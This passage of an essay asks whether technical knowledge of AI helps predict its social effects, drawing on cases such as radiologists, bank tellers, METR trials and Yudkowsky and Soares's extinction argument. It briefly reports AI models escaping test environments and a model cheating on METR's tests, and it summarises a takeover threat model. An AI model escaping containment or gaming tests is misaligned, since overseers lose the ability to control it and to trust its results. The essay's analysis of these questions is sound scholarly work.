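The inequality doesn't show how fast the information disappears, but a toy example can. Take four yes-or-no questions. Can AI draft contracts as well as a junior lawyer? Do law firms buy it? Do professional bodies let firms use it without a lawyer checking every draft? Does the number of junior lawyers fall? Suppose that each answer matches the one before it 80% of the time and is the opposite 20% of the time. An engineer who knows the first answer for certain can predict the second with 80% accuracy. Her prediction of the third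 is right if both links pass on their state or both reverse it, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In general, if each link passes on its state with probability r, her accuracy after n links is

1/2 + 1/2 × (2r − 1)ⁿ.

After three links, the forecaster is right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If she states those odds, her expected Brier score is 0.238, barely better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. The best models in the Fragile Families Challenge helped about as much in predicting evictions. But if each link passes on its state 95% of the time, she is still right 86% of the time after three links, and her Brier score is 0.117. Much of the dispute about technical knowledge is about how reliably each link passes on its state, and nobody has measured that for any real chain of this kind.

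The toy example also unrealistically treats yes and no alike. If AI can't draft contracts, it is unlikely to replace the people who do. Suppose a "no" always leads to another "no", while a "yes" leads to another "yes" 80% of the time. An engineer who knows the system can't do the work can then be certain it won't reduce the number of junior lawyers. If she knows it can do the work, the chance of a reduction is 0.8³, or about 51%. Technical knowledge may therefore be more useful for ruling outcomes out than for predicting them. Even a "no" isn't certain in practice, because claims about what AI can do are sometimes self-fulfilling.

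### The radiologists

A forecaster can also get the direction of a link's effect wrong. A link that reverses its input 95% of the time is as informative as one that preserves it 95% of the time, but only if the forecaster knows that it reverses.

The best-known failure of this kind concerns radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training them. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers that neither of the two eminent AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

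The ten years have now passed. American radiologists earned $571,000 on average in 2025, and demand for them is growing fast. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke, according to the British magazine Prospect.

Hinton explained his mistake in an interview in June, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had overlooked that demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people want many more of them when they become cheaper. If AI cuts the time a radiologist spends on each scan by 40%, a 67% rise in the number of scans would leave hospitals needing just as many radiologists, and a larger rise would leave them needing more. He had also misunderstood the job. He had based his idea of it on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found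 a post that involved only reading scans. Most radiologists also do other work, such as discussing treatment.

A health economist or a hospital manager could have told Hinton both of these facts in 2016 without knowing anything about neural networks. The technical part of his forecast was much better. AI now helps to read a great many scans, though he admits he was "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all of them eventually, but he says he doesn't know whether there will be more or fewer radiologists.

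Hinton's accounts of the error have varied, which makes the forecast harder to judge. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* summarises another talk, in which he said he had underestimated the time needed by a factor of about three. That would move his five-year deadline to about 2031. But he also advised people to stop training radiologists, and anyone who followed that advice in 2016 would have made the present shortage worse. Some people may have done so, as a doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few who chose other careers because of such predictions.

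Hinton now uses elasticity of demand to predict which jobs are at risk. He thinks call centres will lose all their staff, because people don't make many more complaints when complaining gets easier. His interviewer replied that when AI takes the simple calls, companies let their staff spend longer on difficult ones, which can be good for business. So even a forecaster who considers elasticity may not know how elastic the demand for a particular kind of work is.

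Translators and copywriters have lost a lot of work to AI, so one famous error doesn't show that capability never leads to job losses. If Hinton had made the same argument about translators in 2016, still ignoring elasticity, his prediction would look quite good today.

### Forty-seven per cent

Three years before Hinton judged one occupation by instinct, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013) tried to assess them all in *The Future of Employment*. At a workshop in Oxford, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, based on descriptions of their tasks. They then trained a statistical model on nine features, such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion each occupation required, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47%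 of American employment.

Frey and Osborne's 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that machines might be able to do within "perhaps a decade or two". They said they weren't estimating how many jobs employers would actually automate, but many people took the figure as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Critics point out that the United States had over 20 million more jobs in 2025 than in 2013, but that doesn't refute an estimate of what machines could do.

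Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) made a better objection in a paper for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They pointed out that people with the same job title do different things, and that many spend part of their time on tasks that are hard to automate. They kept Frey and Osborne's estimates as their starting point but used a survey of what individual workers did, and the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%. The technical judgements were largely the same in both studies, and most of the difference came from how closely the researchers looked at people's work.

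The technical judgements haven't held up well either. Frey and Osborne thought that creativity and social skill would hold machines back, and their model gave lawyers, writers and software developers each about a 4% probability of being automated. Since then, language models have become better at writing and programming than at most manual work. This error was about what machines would be able to do, which engineers ought to judge best, and better economics would not have corrected it.

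### Cash machines

Frey and Osborne ranked bank tellers among the occupations most at risk, with a probability of 98%. By then, tellers were already a standard example of workers whom a machine had failed to replace. American banks installed cash machines from the 1970s onwards, yet the number of tellers did not collapse. The economist James Bessen explained why in *Learning by Doing* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, the average city branch went from 20 tellers to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of city branches rose by 43%. Together, these changes reduced the number of tellers in city branches by only about 7% (13/20 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services.

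Banks opened more branches partly because cash machines made them cheaper to run. But in the 1980s and 1990s, American legislators also relaxed the laws that had restricted where banks could open branches. Without that legal change, which no engineer could have predicted by studying the machines, many more tellers might have lost their jobs.

The number of tellers in the United States later fell, from roughly 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 by 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had begun to bank on their phones, and banks closed branches that fewer people visited. Cash machines had taken over part of a teller's job inside the branch, but banking apps removed much of the need for the branch.

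A forecaster in 1975 who knew exactly what a cash machine could do would probably have expected tellers to disappear, and would have been wrong for thirty years. A forecaster in 2008 who had learned from that mistake and predicted that technology would keep creating work for tellers would have been wrong almost immediately. Optimists about AI and jobs often mention only the period before 2008, though pessimists could as easily mention only what happened afterward.

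### Why adoption takes longer than invention

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the most developed case that what AI can do only loosely determines what society does with it. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did, with major effects that unfold over decades and through choices that people and institutions control.

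"AI as Normal Technology" divides the process by which AI affects society into invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person or firm deciding to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of use, which may require changes to firms, habits and laws). Each stage has its own speed limit. Invention can be very fast, but a product has to work reliably in places its makers didn't foresee. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the clues it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had already spotted the problem.

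Electricity is their main example of slow diffusion. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from switching their power source until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also meant training workers differently and giving them more autonomy.

Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to the pace of invention, and a hypothetical example shows why. If a technology takes 2 years to invent, 3 to turn into products and 15 to spread through the economy, inventing it instantly shortens the process only from 20 years to 18. Faster invention would matter much more if it also shortened the later stages, for example by producing better systems that people needed less training to use.

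Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument to law too. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving. AI that could craft legal arguments well would change the profession much more, but that skill is much harder to test. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that cheaper legal work may just intensify competition. If both sides in a lawsuit can produce twice as many documents, the lawyers will stay busy and neither client will be better off.

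The guide also discusses "What 2026 looks like", a scenario written in 2021 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of "AI 2027". Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about the effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This is weak evidence, because it concerns only one forecaster and two of his critics chose the case. But the chain would produce this pattern, which also matches what Wise found in American predictions from 1890 to 1940. Narayanan and Kapoor add that few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions. Many people had predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but this had not materialised when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote.

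AI's social effects can be unpredictable even if we can predict that they will take decades, because that forecast is about their timing and not what they will be. The forecast is based on earlier technologies, and its weakness is that AI may not be comparable to them. Electrification required rebuilding factories, whereas anyone with a phone and an internet connection can use a chatbot today. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from changing how one works. That is true, but it doesn't show that the change will take as long as it did for electricity.

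### What the 2026 figures show

Whether AI adoption looks fast or slow depends on what researchers count. In August 2024, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, compared with 20% who had used personal computers three years after they went on sale. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. But most users in 2024 didn't use it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an estimate that it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

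By May 2026, 62% of Americans were using generative AI, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Nearly nine in ten users used it every week, but only a quarter of them, or roughly 15% of Americans, used it every day. Two surveys show use at work still rising, towards 50% of workers, while a third shows a fall. Between May and July, executives in seven countries also reported their firms' plans. In most of these countries, they expected fewer firms to be using generative AI in three years, with American, British and German firms expecting the largest decreases. This is hard to interpret. Perhaps some firms have tried generative AI and been disappointed. But as MacIntyre pointed out, executives can't easily predict decisions they haven't made yet, and three years ago few of them could have described the tools they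 now use.

*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), a blog post, discusses an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that firms won't adopt AI any faster even if it improves itself. This seems right about existing firms. But a firm that is slow to adopt AI can still lose customers to a new rival that uses it from the start.

The effects of AI should be easiest to see in programming, because programmers adopted it early and it is very good at their work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, though afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster. METR also asked economists and machine-learning researchers to predict the result, and both groups expected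 AI to save nearly 40% of the time. Knowing the technology gave the machine-learning researchers no advantage, even though the question was only one step removed from what AI can do.

The tools have improved a lot since then. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial, in which programmers from the first one took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. Many participants had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made the savings look smaller than they were. METR thought that AI was likely speeding programmers up by then, but that it could no longer measure by how much from this trial. Faster programming may add little to what customers get if firms can't test and sell the extra software. For the economy as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the evidence on productivity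 as early and mixed, though gains are measurable in narrow tasks.

### Young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign that AI was destroying jobs across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers had widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

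The 19% figure compares the change in young people's employment in exposed occupations with the change in less exposed ones. If their employment had grown by 10% in the less exposed occupations, a 19% gap would mean it had fallen by about 11% in the exposed ones, since 1.10 × 0.81 is about 0.89. The figure doesn't measure unemployment, because some of the young people missing from exposed occupations will have found other work.

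Not everyone accepts that AI is the cause. Economists at Google blamed interest rates, Fortune (2026) reports. Other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in America and Britain, but SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, dates the start of these effects to 2022. This timing counts against the AI explanation, because ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November that year, while American interest rates had been rising since March. But the gap kept growing after the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tried to control for other economic shocks. The research is still at an early stage, as the title of a Brookings review indicates (*Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*). AI probably explains part of the gap, but it would be rash to say how much.

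If AI is the cause, these results are some of the best evidence that technical knowledge can help predict a social outcome. Researchers classify an occupation as "exposed" by judging which of its tasks AI can do or by observing which ones people already use it for. A measure of that kind has helped to identify the occupations where young people fared worse, but it shows no similar pattern among experienced workers. An engineer who knew in 2022 what language models would be able to do might have guessed the occupations correctly. To guess which age group would fare worse, she would also have needed to know what employers want from beginners and how reluctant they are to dismiss people they have already trained.

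### When the chain is short

In all these cases, firms decide whether to use a tool, but AI can also affect people without any such decision. If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital has not adopted anything, and no regulator or union has had a chance to respond. The chain then has one or two links, and the harm depends mostly on what the agent can do, how often agents try such things and how good the hospital's defences are. Engineers and security specialists are the right people to ask about all three. This route to social effects isn't purely hypothetical, since OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed incidents in which its models got out of their test environments.

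AI companies can also put new capabilities to use quickly themselves. A company that uses its own system to speed up research doesn't have to persuade a cautious hospital or wait for a court. *Lab vs. Life*, a comparison of the two views, points out that in "AI 2027" superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from a long exchange between research and practical use. If the "AI 2027" scenario is right, the most important events happen before AI has begun to spread through society in the ordinary way, and facts about the systems matter more than facts about the firms that might adopt them.

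Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main obstacles lie outside the technology. A drug trial takes years because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients, and a smarter designer can't make their bodies respond sooner. They add that societies will refuse to let anyone experiment on them too quickly. This argument is persuasive for medicine and economic policy, but less so for software, which a system can write and test in seconds, or for an AI system that ignores the rules its makers set. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and elsewhere that, if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong. The signs of acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in November therefore bear directly on their argument, although those signs concern only capability.

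The number of links between AI and society therefore depends on the route. Contract drafting has several, most of them slow, while a cyberattack has few. A forecaster has to decide which route she is asking about before she can tell whose knowledge she needs. Technical people can at least help with that decision, because they are likely to notice a short route before anyone else.

### Is it really an argument about history?

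Some scholars think that even the general question of whether AI will profoundly change society is less technical than people suppose. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think it will, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They argue that the two camps differ mainly over history and philosophy. The camps disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether technological progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stagnate. Fisher and Severini say that neither camp can prove its answers scientifically.

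Extrapolations of technological growth have failed in both directions. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal production and assuming no limit, predicted that the pace of technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth usually levels off in an S-shaped curve, assumed that the limit was near and calculated that internet use would settle at around 72%. In the United States it has passed 90%. Knowing how a steam engine or a modem works wouldn't have helped either of them choose the right growth curve.

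Fisher and Severini also model progress as speeding up if innovations overcome bottlenecks and stalling if they don't. For the second possibility, they cite work suggesting that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years, so new ideas take more and more effort.

They are right that people's views of history strongly shape these debates, and that many engineers don't realise they hold such a view. But they go too far in suggesting that the questions aren't technical. People can partly test whether AI can do research, and the answer affects whether research productivity will keep falling. The question about biological intelligence also matters less than they imply. A junior lawyer who loses her job to a machine is out of work whether or not a philosopher would call the machine intelligent. Their proposal to bring in more historians, philosophers and political theorists would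 be more convincing if people in those fields had a record of good forecasts. The social scientists who tried to forecast American trends in 2020 mostly failed to beat simple extrapolation. People from these fields may be more useful for noticing hidden assumptions than for improving forecasts.

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024) argue in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* that a technology's effects depend heavily on when and where it appears. They ask readers to imagine that physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s instead of the 1940s. The physics would have been the same, but the bomb would have arrived during the Great Depression, as extremist movements were growing and before the alliances of the Second World War had formed. Countries might have used it early in regional wars, or it might have frightened them into diplomacy. Virmajoki and Laakkonen therefore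 suggest that forecasters write one set of scenarios for AI and another for the society around it, then work out what happens when each version of AI enters each version of society.

The links in the chain therefore change over time. An AI system that drafts contracts might create work for lawyers if it arrives in a boom, when firms have more clients than they can handle, and destroy jobs if it arrives in a slump. An average over past technologies would then hide how the effect depends on economic conditions, which is what a forecaster most needs to know. The method is limited because nobody can check what would have happened in the 1930s. It also produces possibilities without probabilities, so combining four versions of AI with five of society gives twenty futures but no estimate of how likely each one is.

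Technical knowledge was more useful in the real history of the atomic bomb than it is in the thought experiment. The physicist Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and offered it to the British War Office to keep it secret, but the War Office turned him down. He couldn't have known that a world war would be under way when the bomb was ready, or that two hostile blocs would then spend decades building more. But he saw that the idea had military uses years before most politicians did, and in August 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about them. A diplomat who understood Europe far better than Szilard, but didn't know the physics, would not have known to worry about uranium.

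## Can an outcome be predicted when the path to it cannot?

Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb without foreseeing the war in which a country would first use it. His success suggests a reply to the argument from contingency. Even if nobody can predict the discoveries, decisions and accidents along the way, the outcome may still be predictable if nearly every path leads to it. Someone who makes this reply can accept all of MacIntyre's sources of unpredictability and need only deny that surprises along the way usually change the outcome.

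### Many routes to one end

Melting ice is a standard example. If someone drops a 20-gram ice cube into 200 grams of water at 80°C, nobody can work out where a given molecule will be ten minutes later. But the ice will melt, and if no heat escapes, the water will end up at about 65°C. The molecules can share the heat evenly in vastly more ways than unevenly, so practically every path leads to the same result. Physicists can also calculate when the ice would not all melt. With equal weights of ice and water, some ice would be left unless the water started at about 80°C or hotter.

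The reasoning works for any outcome. Suppose a forecaster lists the possible paths, gives each path i a probability wᵢ, and judges that it leads to the outcome with probability qᵢ. The probability of the outcome is then

w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

If every q lies between 0.95 and 0.99, so does the total, whatever the values of w. She can then be confident of the outcome without knowing which path will lead to it. But if one path leads there 95% of the time and another only 10%, she has to know which is more likely. She may also have missed some paths. If the missing ones have a combined probability of 0.2 and none leads to the outcome, the total could be as low as 0.76.

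Some predictions about society seem to pass this test. A safe but not very interesting one is that few people in 2060 will make a living by copying figures from one paper form to another. That could happen because software reads the forms, offices give up paper, or AI does the whole job. A war that destroyed most computers could bring the work back, but that seems unlikely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, apply the idea to AI. Their example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. An opponent can't foresee its moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well as the program, but she can easily foresee that it will win. They make this point on the website of their 2025 book, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*

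Yudkowsky's older essay *Belief in Intelligence* explains what a person must know to predict an outcome without being able to predict the path to it. He imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive, even without knowing where they started. To make that prediction, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

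In chess, the rules fix the goal and give both players equal forces. A mediocre amateur who starts with an extra queen can usually beat Stockfish, so skill at choosing moves doesn't guarantee a win from a bad enough position. A strong program may also have hidden weaknesses. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote about AlphaGo, Google's Go program, while it was winning the first three games of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Its loss in the fourth surprised him, and he added a note saying that it had partly invalidated what he had written. AlphaGo still won the match 4–1. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that Stockfish sometimes misses things that beginners can see, yet it beats everybody. A program with flaws can still win predictably, but people know this about Stockfish because they have watched it play thousands of games.

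### Patterns and particulars

Hayek, whose doubts about predicting complex systems Sunstein shares, still thought social scientists could predict some general features of society, though few particular events. He set out this view in a 1964 paper, *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974). In the lecture, he called these "pattern predictions" and illustrated them with a ball game between evenly matched players. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one she is watching and know what kinds of moves to expect. To predict the result, she would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment, which she can't find out.

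Hayek also explained why society is less predictable than ice. He borrowed a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver between unorganised and organised complexity. The water in the glass has unorganised complexity. Nothing would change if two of its molecules swapped places, so a scientist can use averages instead of facts about each molecule. Society has organised complexity, which means the result also depends on how the parts connect, and averages aren't enough. For example, a great deal could change if a prime minister and a bus driver swapped places.

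Hayek made a pattern prediction in the lecture itself. He blamed the economic policy of the time for drawing workers into jobs that could last only while inflation kept accelerating, and said substantial unemployment would follow as soon as the acceleration stopped. He gave no date or figure. In the early 1980s, central banks brought inflation down sharply, and American unemployment reached 10.8%. The prediction was right, but its success is weak evidence for his explanation, because economists who rejected his theory also expected high interest rates to raise unemployment.

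Pattern predictions are generally harder to refute than precise ones, but Hayek insisted that they can still turn out false and so carry information about the world. *Hayek’s The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 paper, describes a hard choice between theories that are easy to test and theories that give insight into complex subjects. Scheall adds in *Lesser degrees of explanation* that Hayek's account implies that an inadequate theory can cause difficulty, as missing data can. For example, a spectator who mistakes rugby for football will expect the wrong moves even if she watches closely.

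### Easy calls

Yudkowsky shares Hayek's pessimism about predicting particulars. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, a 2008 blog post, he warned against claiming to know much about most of the future, and said that outcomes which seem inevitable should be rare. On this view, a good futurist picks out those few outcomes rather than describing life in 2060. He thinks the eventual arrival of AGI is one of them, because researchers keep working on the problem and the human brain shows that it can be solved, but he doesn't claim to know when it will arrive.

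*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls such exceptions "easy calls". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a mostly favourable review, quotes the passage that introduces them. Its examples are an ice cube in hot water and a lottery ticket, which will almost certainly lose even though nobody knows which numbers will win. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that human extinction is also an easy call if anyone builds superintelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

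1. Developers don't design an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody understands what grows inside.
2. A system made in this way will end up with goals that its developers didn't intend.
3. Once it is far more capable than people, it could defeat them, although nobody can say how.
4. Its goals would lead it to put the Earth to uses that leave no survivors.
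5. Developers can test their safety methods only on weaker systems, and those methods then have to work the first time on a system that could kill everyone.

To support the second step, they compare training with evolution. Aliens watching our ancestors might have predicted that people would like energy-rich food, but they would probably not have predicted ice cream. To support the third, they cite the Aztecs, who could not have foreseen guns.

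The chess example supports only the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wanted. Yudkowsky could predict the drive to the airport because he knew where his friend wanted to go, but the ice cream example implies that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. His answer resembles the lottery example in his 2008 post, in which a man puts his chance of winning at fifty-fifty because "either I win or I don't", although one combination wins and millions lose. Similarly, if only a tiny share of possible goals would lead a powerful system to keep people alive, a forecaster can predict that it probably won't do so without knowing which goal it will have.

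But organisers design a lottery so that every combination is equally likely, and nobody has shown that the possible goals of AI systems are equally likely. Developers train these systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful. This might make goals that include human survival much more likely than they would be if every goal were equally likely, or it might produce systems that only seem to have such goals. The central disagreement seems to be about which of these the training does, and it is partly technical.

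Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less sure that it would, and he thinks the comparison with melting ice implies too much certainty. But he doubts that the exact probability matters, because he believes nobody should build such a system whether the risk is 10% or 90%. He is persuaded by the book's more modest claim that it is not an easy call that everything will be fine. That claim is much easier to defend, because one plausible path to disaster is enough to support it.

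Other reviewers were harsher. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that the book offers thought experiments and unexamined premises instead. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks the argument depends on unsettled matters. If a conclusion needs three independent premises and a reader is 90% sure of each, she should be only 73% sure that all three are true. The book describes many routes to the same outcome, which makes its prediction more likely to be right, but its argument also relies on many premises, which makes the prediction less likely to be right.

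Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book lacks evidence and that nobody could show it to be false. They work at an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they aren't neutral, but the complaint deserves an answer. If the final prediction came true, nobody would be left to confirm it, but the earlier steps are easier to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating on METR's tests is some evidence that developers don't always get the behaviour they want, though cheating on a test is very different from wanting something incompatible with human survival.

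Yudkowsky's own record may also be relevant. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticises his earlier confident predictions about technology. Its writer later said that a second version would either drop the claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that easy predictions can fail, and give the example of Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant who survived when her plane broke apart in the air in 1972.

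### Inventions that several people make at once

Outside physics and chess, simultaneous invention is probably the best evidence that different paths can lead to the same result. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented. Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He argued that they are the norm, and that even a discovery credited to one person may have had others working towards it, because scientists often abandon their work when a rival publishes first.

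These cases suggest that if a laboratory founder chose another career, somebody else would often build much the same thing. But Newton and Leibniz had read many of the same mathematicians and were working on the same problems, so their example doesn't show that a society with a different history would have invented calculus at about the same time.

Lists of simultaneous discoveries also don't show how many discoveries people failed to make. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) with 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples. The table compares the expected results with Merton's cases.

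| People reaching for the same apple, or making the same discovery | Price's apples | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not counted |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close except in the last row. In Price's example, many apples have two or more hands on them, but more than a third have none. So simultaneous discovery can be common even when many possible discoveries go unmade at the time. Someone may still make those discoveries later, so the evidence fits a prediction that a discovery will happen "sooner or later" much better than a prediction that it will happen "within ten years".

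In Economic Affairs, the science writer Matt Ridley puzzles over why few people foresee inventions that look inevitable afterwards. He points out that 21 people have good claims to have invented the light bulb largely independently, and that powered flight would have come only a little later if the Wright brothers had died in a glider accident. Yet a colleague of his wrote a long report on the future of telecoms in 1990 and left out mobile phones. Ridley sat on a House of Lords committee whose 2018 report on AI, published four years before ChatGPT, never mentions large language models. He suggests several explanations, including that knowledge is scattered among many people and that new technologies start slowly and then take off suddenly.

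Distinguishing "inevitable" from "foreseeable" resolves part of the puzzle. An outcome is inevitable if nearly every path leads to it, and foreseeable if somebody can have good reason to expect it beforehand. Melting ice is both. The first Moon landing was foreseeable by early 1969 but hardly inevitable in 1960, since Congress could have refused to pay for it. A radically new concept may be inevitable but not foreseeable, because nobody can describe it yet.

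Ridley's examples also show more foresight than he allows. People trying to make light bulbs expected that someone could make one. Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, but Szilard patented the chain reaction the following year. So an invention may be foreseeable to the few people working on it and to almost nobody else, which is some evidence that technical knowledge helps with prediction. But those few people may not know what the invention will lead to, and the lists leave out people who confidently pursued inventions that never worked.

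### Ends that never arrived

Henry Adams expected technological progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest, and he thought he had found a law as reliable as any in physics. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended his "Law of Acceleration" from coal to human thought. In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), he supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, was the square root of the length of the one before. If the mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next would last about 17 years and the one after that about 4, and thought would reach its limit in 1921. If it lasted 400 years instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

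A careful reader could have rejected Adams's law in 1909, because its results depend on the unit of time, and no real law of history could depend on whether people count in years or months. The law takes the square root of one phase's length to get the length of the next, so a phase of 300 years is followed by one of about 17 years. But 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60 months, or 5 years. Adams seemed to have shown that the end hardly depended on the details, since adding a century to one phase delayed it by only about a century, but that result relied on the same flawed law.

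Other predictions of this kind have failed on timing. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how much computing power the human brain uses and predicted machines of similar ability by about 2010. Computing power grew roughly as he had expected, but nobody yet knew how to use it to build such a machine. In 1983, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge claimed that a transformation by superhuman intelligence was inevitable, but he gave no date, so the claim can never clearly fail. According to Fisher and Severini, he wrote that the process leading to this transformation "cannot yet be predicted" but was "not important".

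### Checking the claim beforehand

A physicist who predicts that an ice cube will melt can rely on a known law and many earlier ice cubes. Someone who makes a similar prediction about society has neither, so she needs a reason to think that different paths would lead to the same outcome. She can make her prediction checkable by stating the outcome precisely, giving a date, and saying which events would lead to a different outcome.

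She can also compare places that have already taken different paths. Suppose she predicts that AI will halve the number of junior lawyers by 2040 whatever professional bodies decide. If she is right, the number should eventually fall by similar amounts in countries with strict and lax rules. If by 2032 it has fallen by 30% where the rules are lax and not at all where they are strict, then either the path matters or the strict countries are much further behind than she thought. Nobody can run this test on a claim about the whole world, such as human extinction, but it works for wages, jobs and schools.

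A feeling of certainty is a much worse test. In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky suggested asking how indignant he would be if a prediction failed. He said he would be shocked to wake up and find banks charging negative interest on loans, so that borrowers repaid less than they borrowed. A commenter replied that this had already happened, at least briefly. In 2019, a Danish bank offered mortgages at a negative rate.

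Bets have limits too. Another commenter on the post paid Yudkowsky $10 for a promise to pay back $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superhuman AI without taking care to make it safe and the world survives. By accepting, Yudkowsky implied that he thought the chance of having to pay was below about 1%. But the bet can be settled only against him, because nobody could collect on it if the world ended.

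### Could AI make the later future easier to predict?

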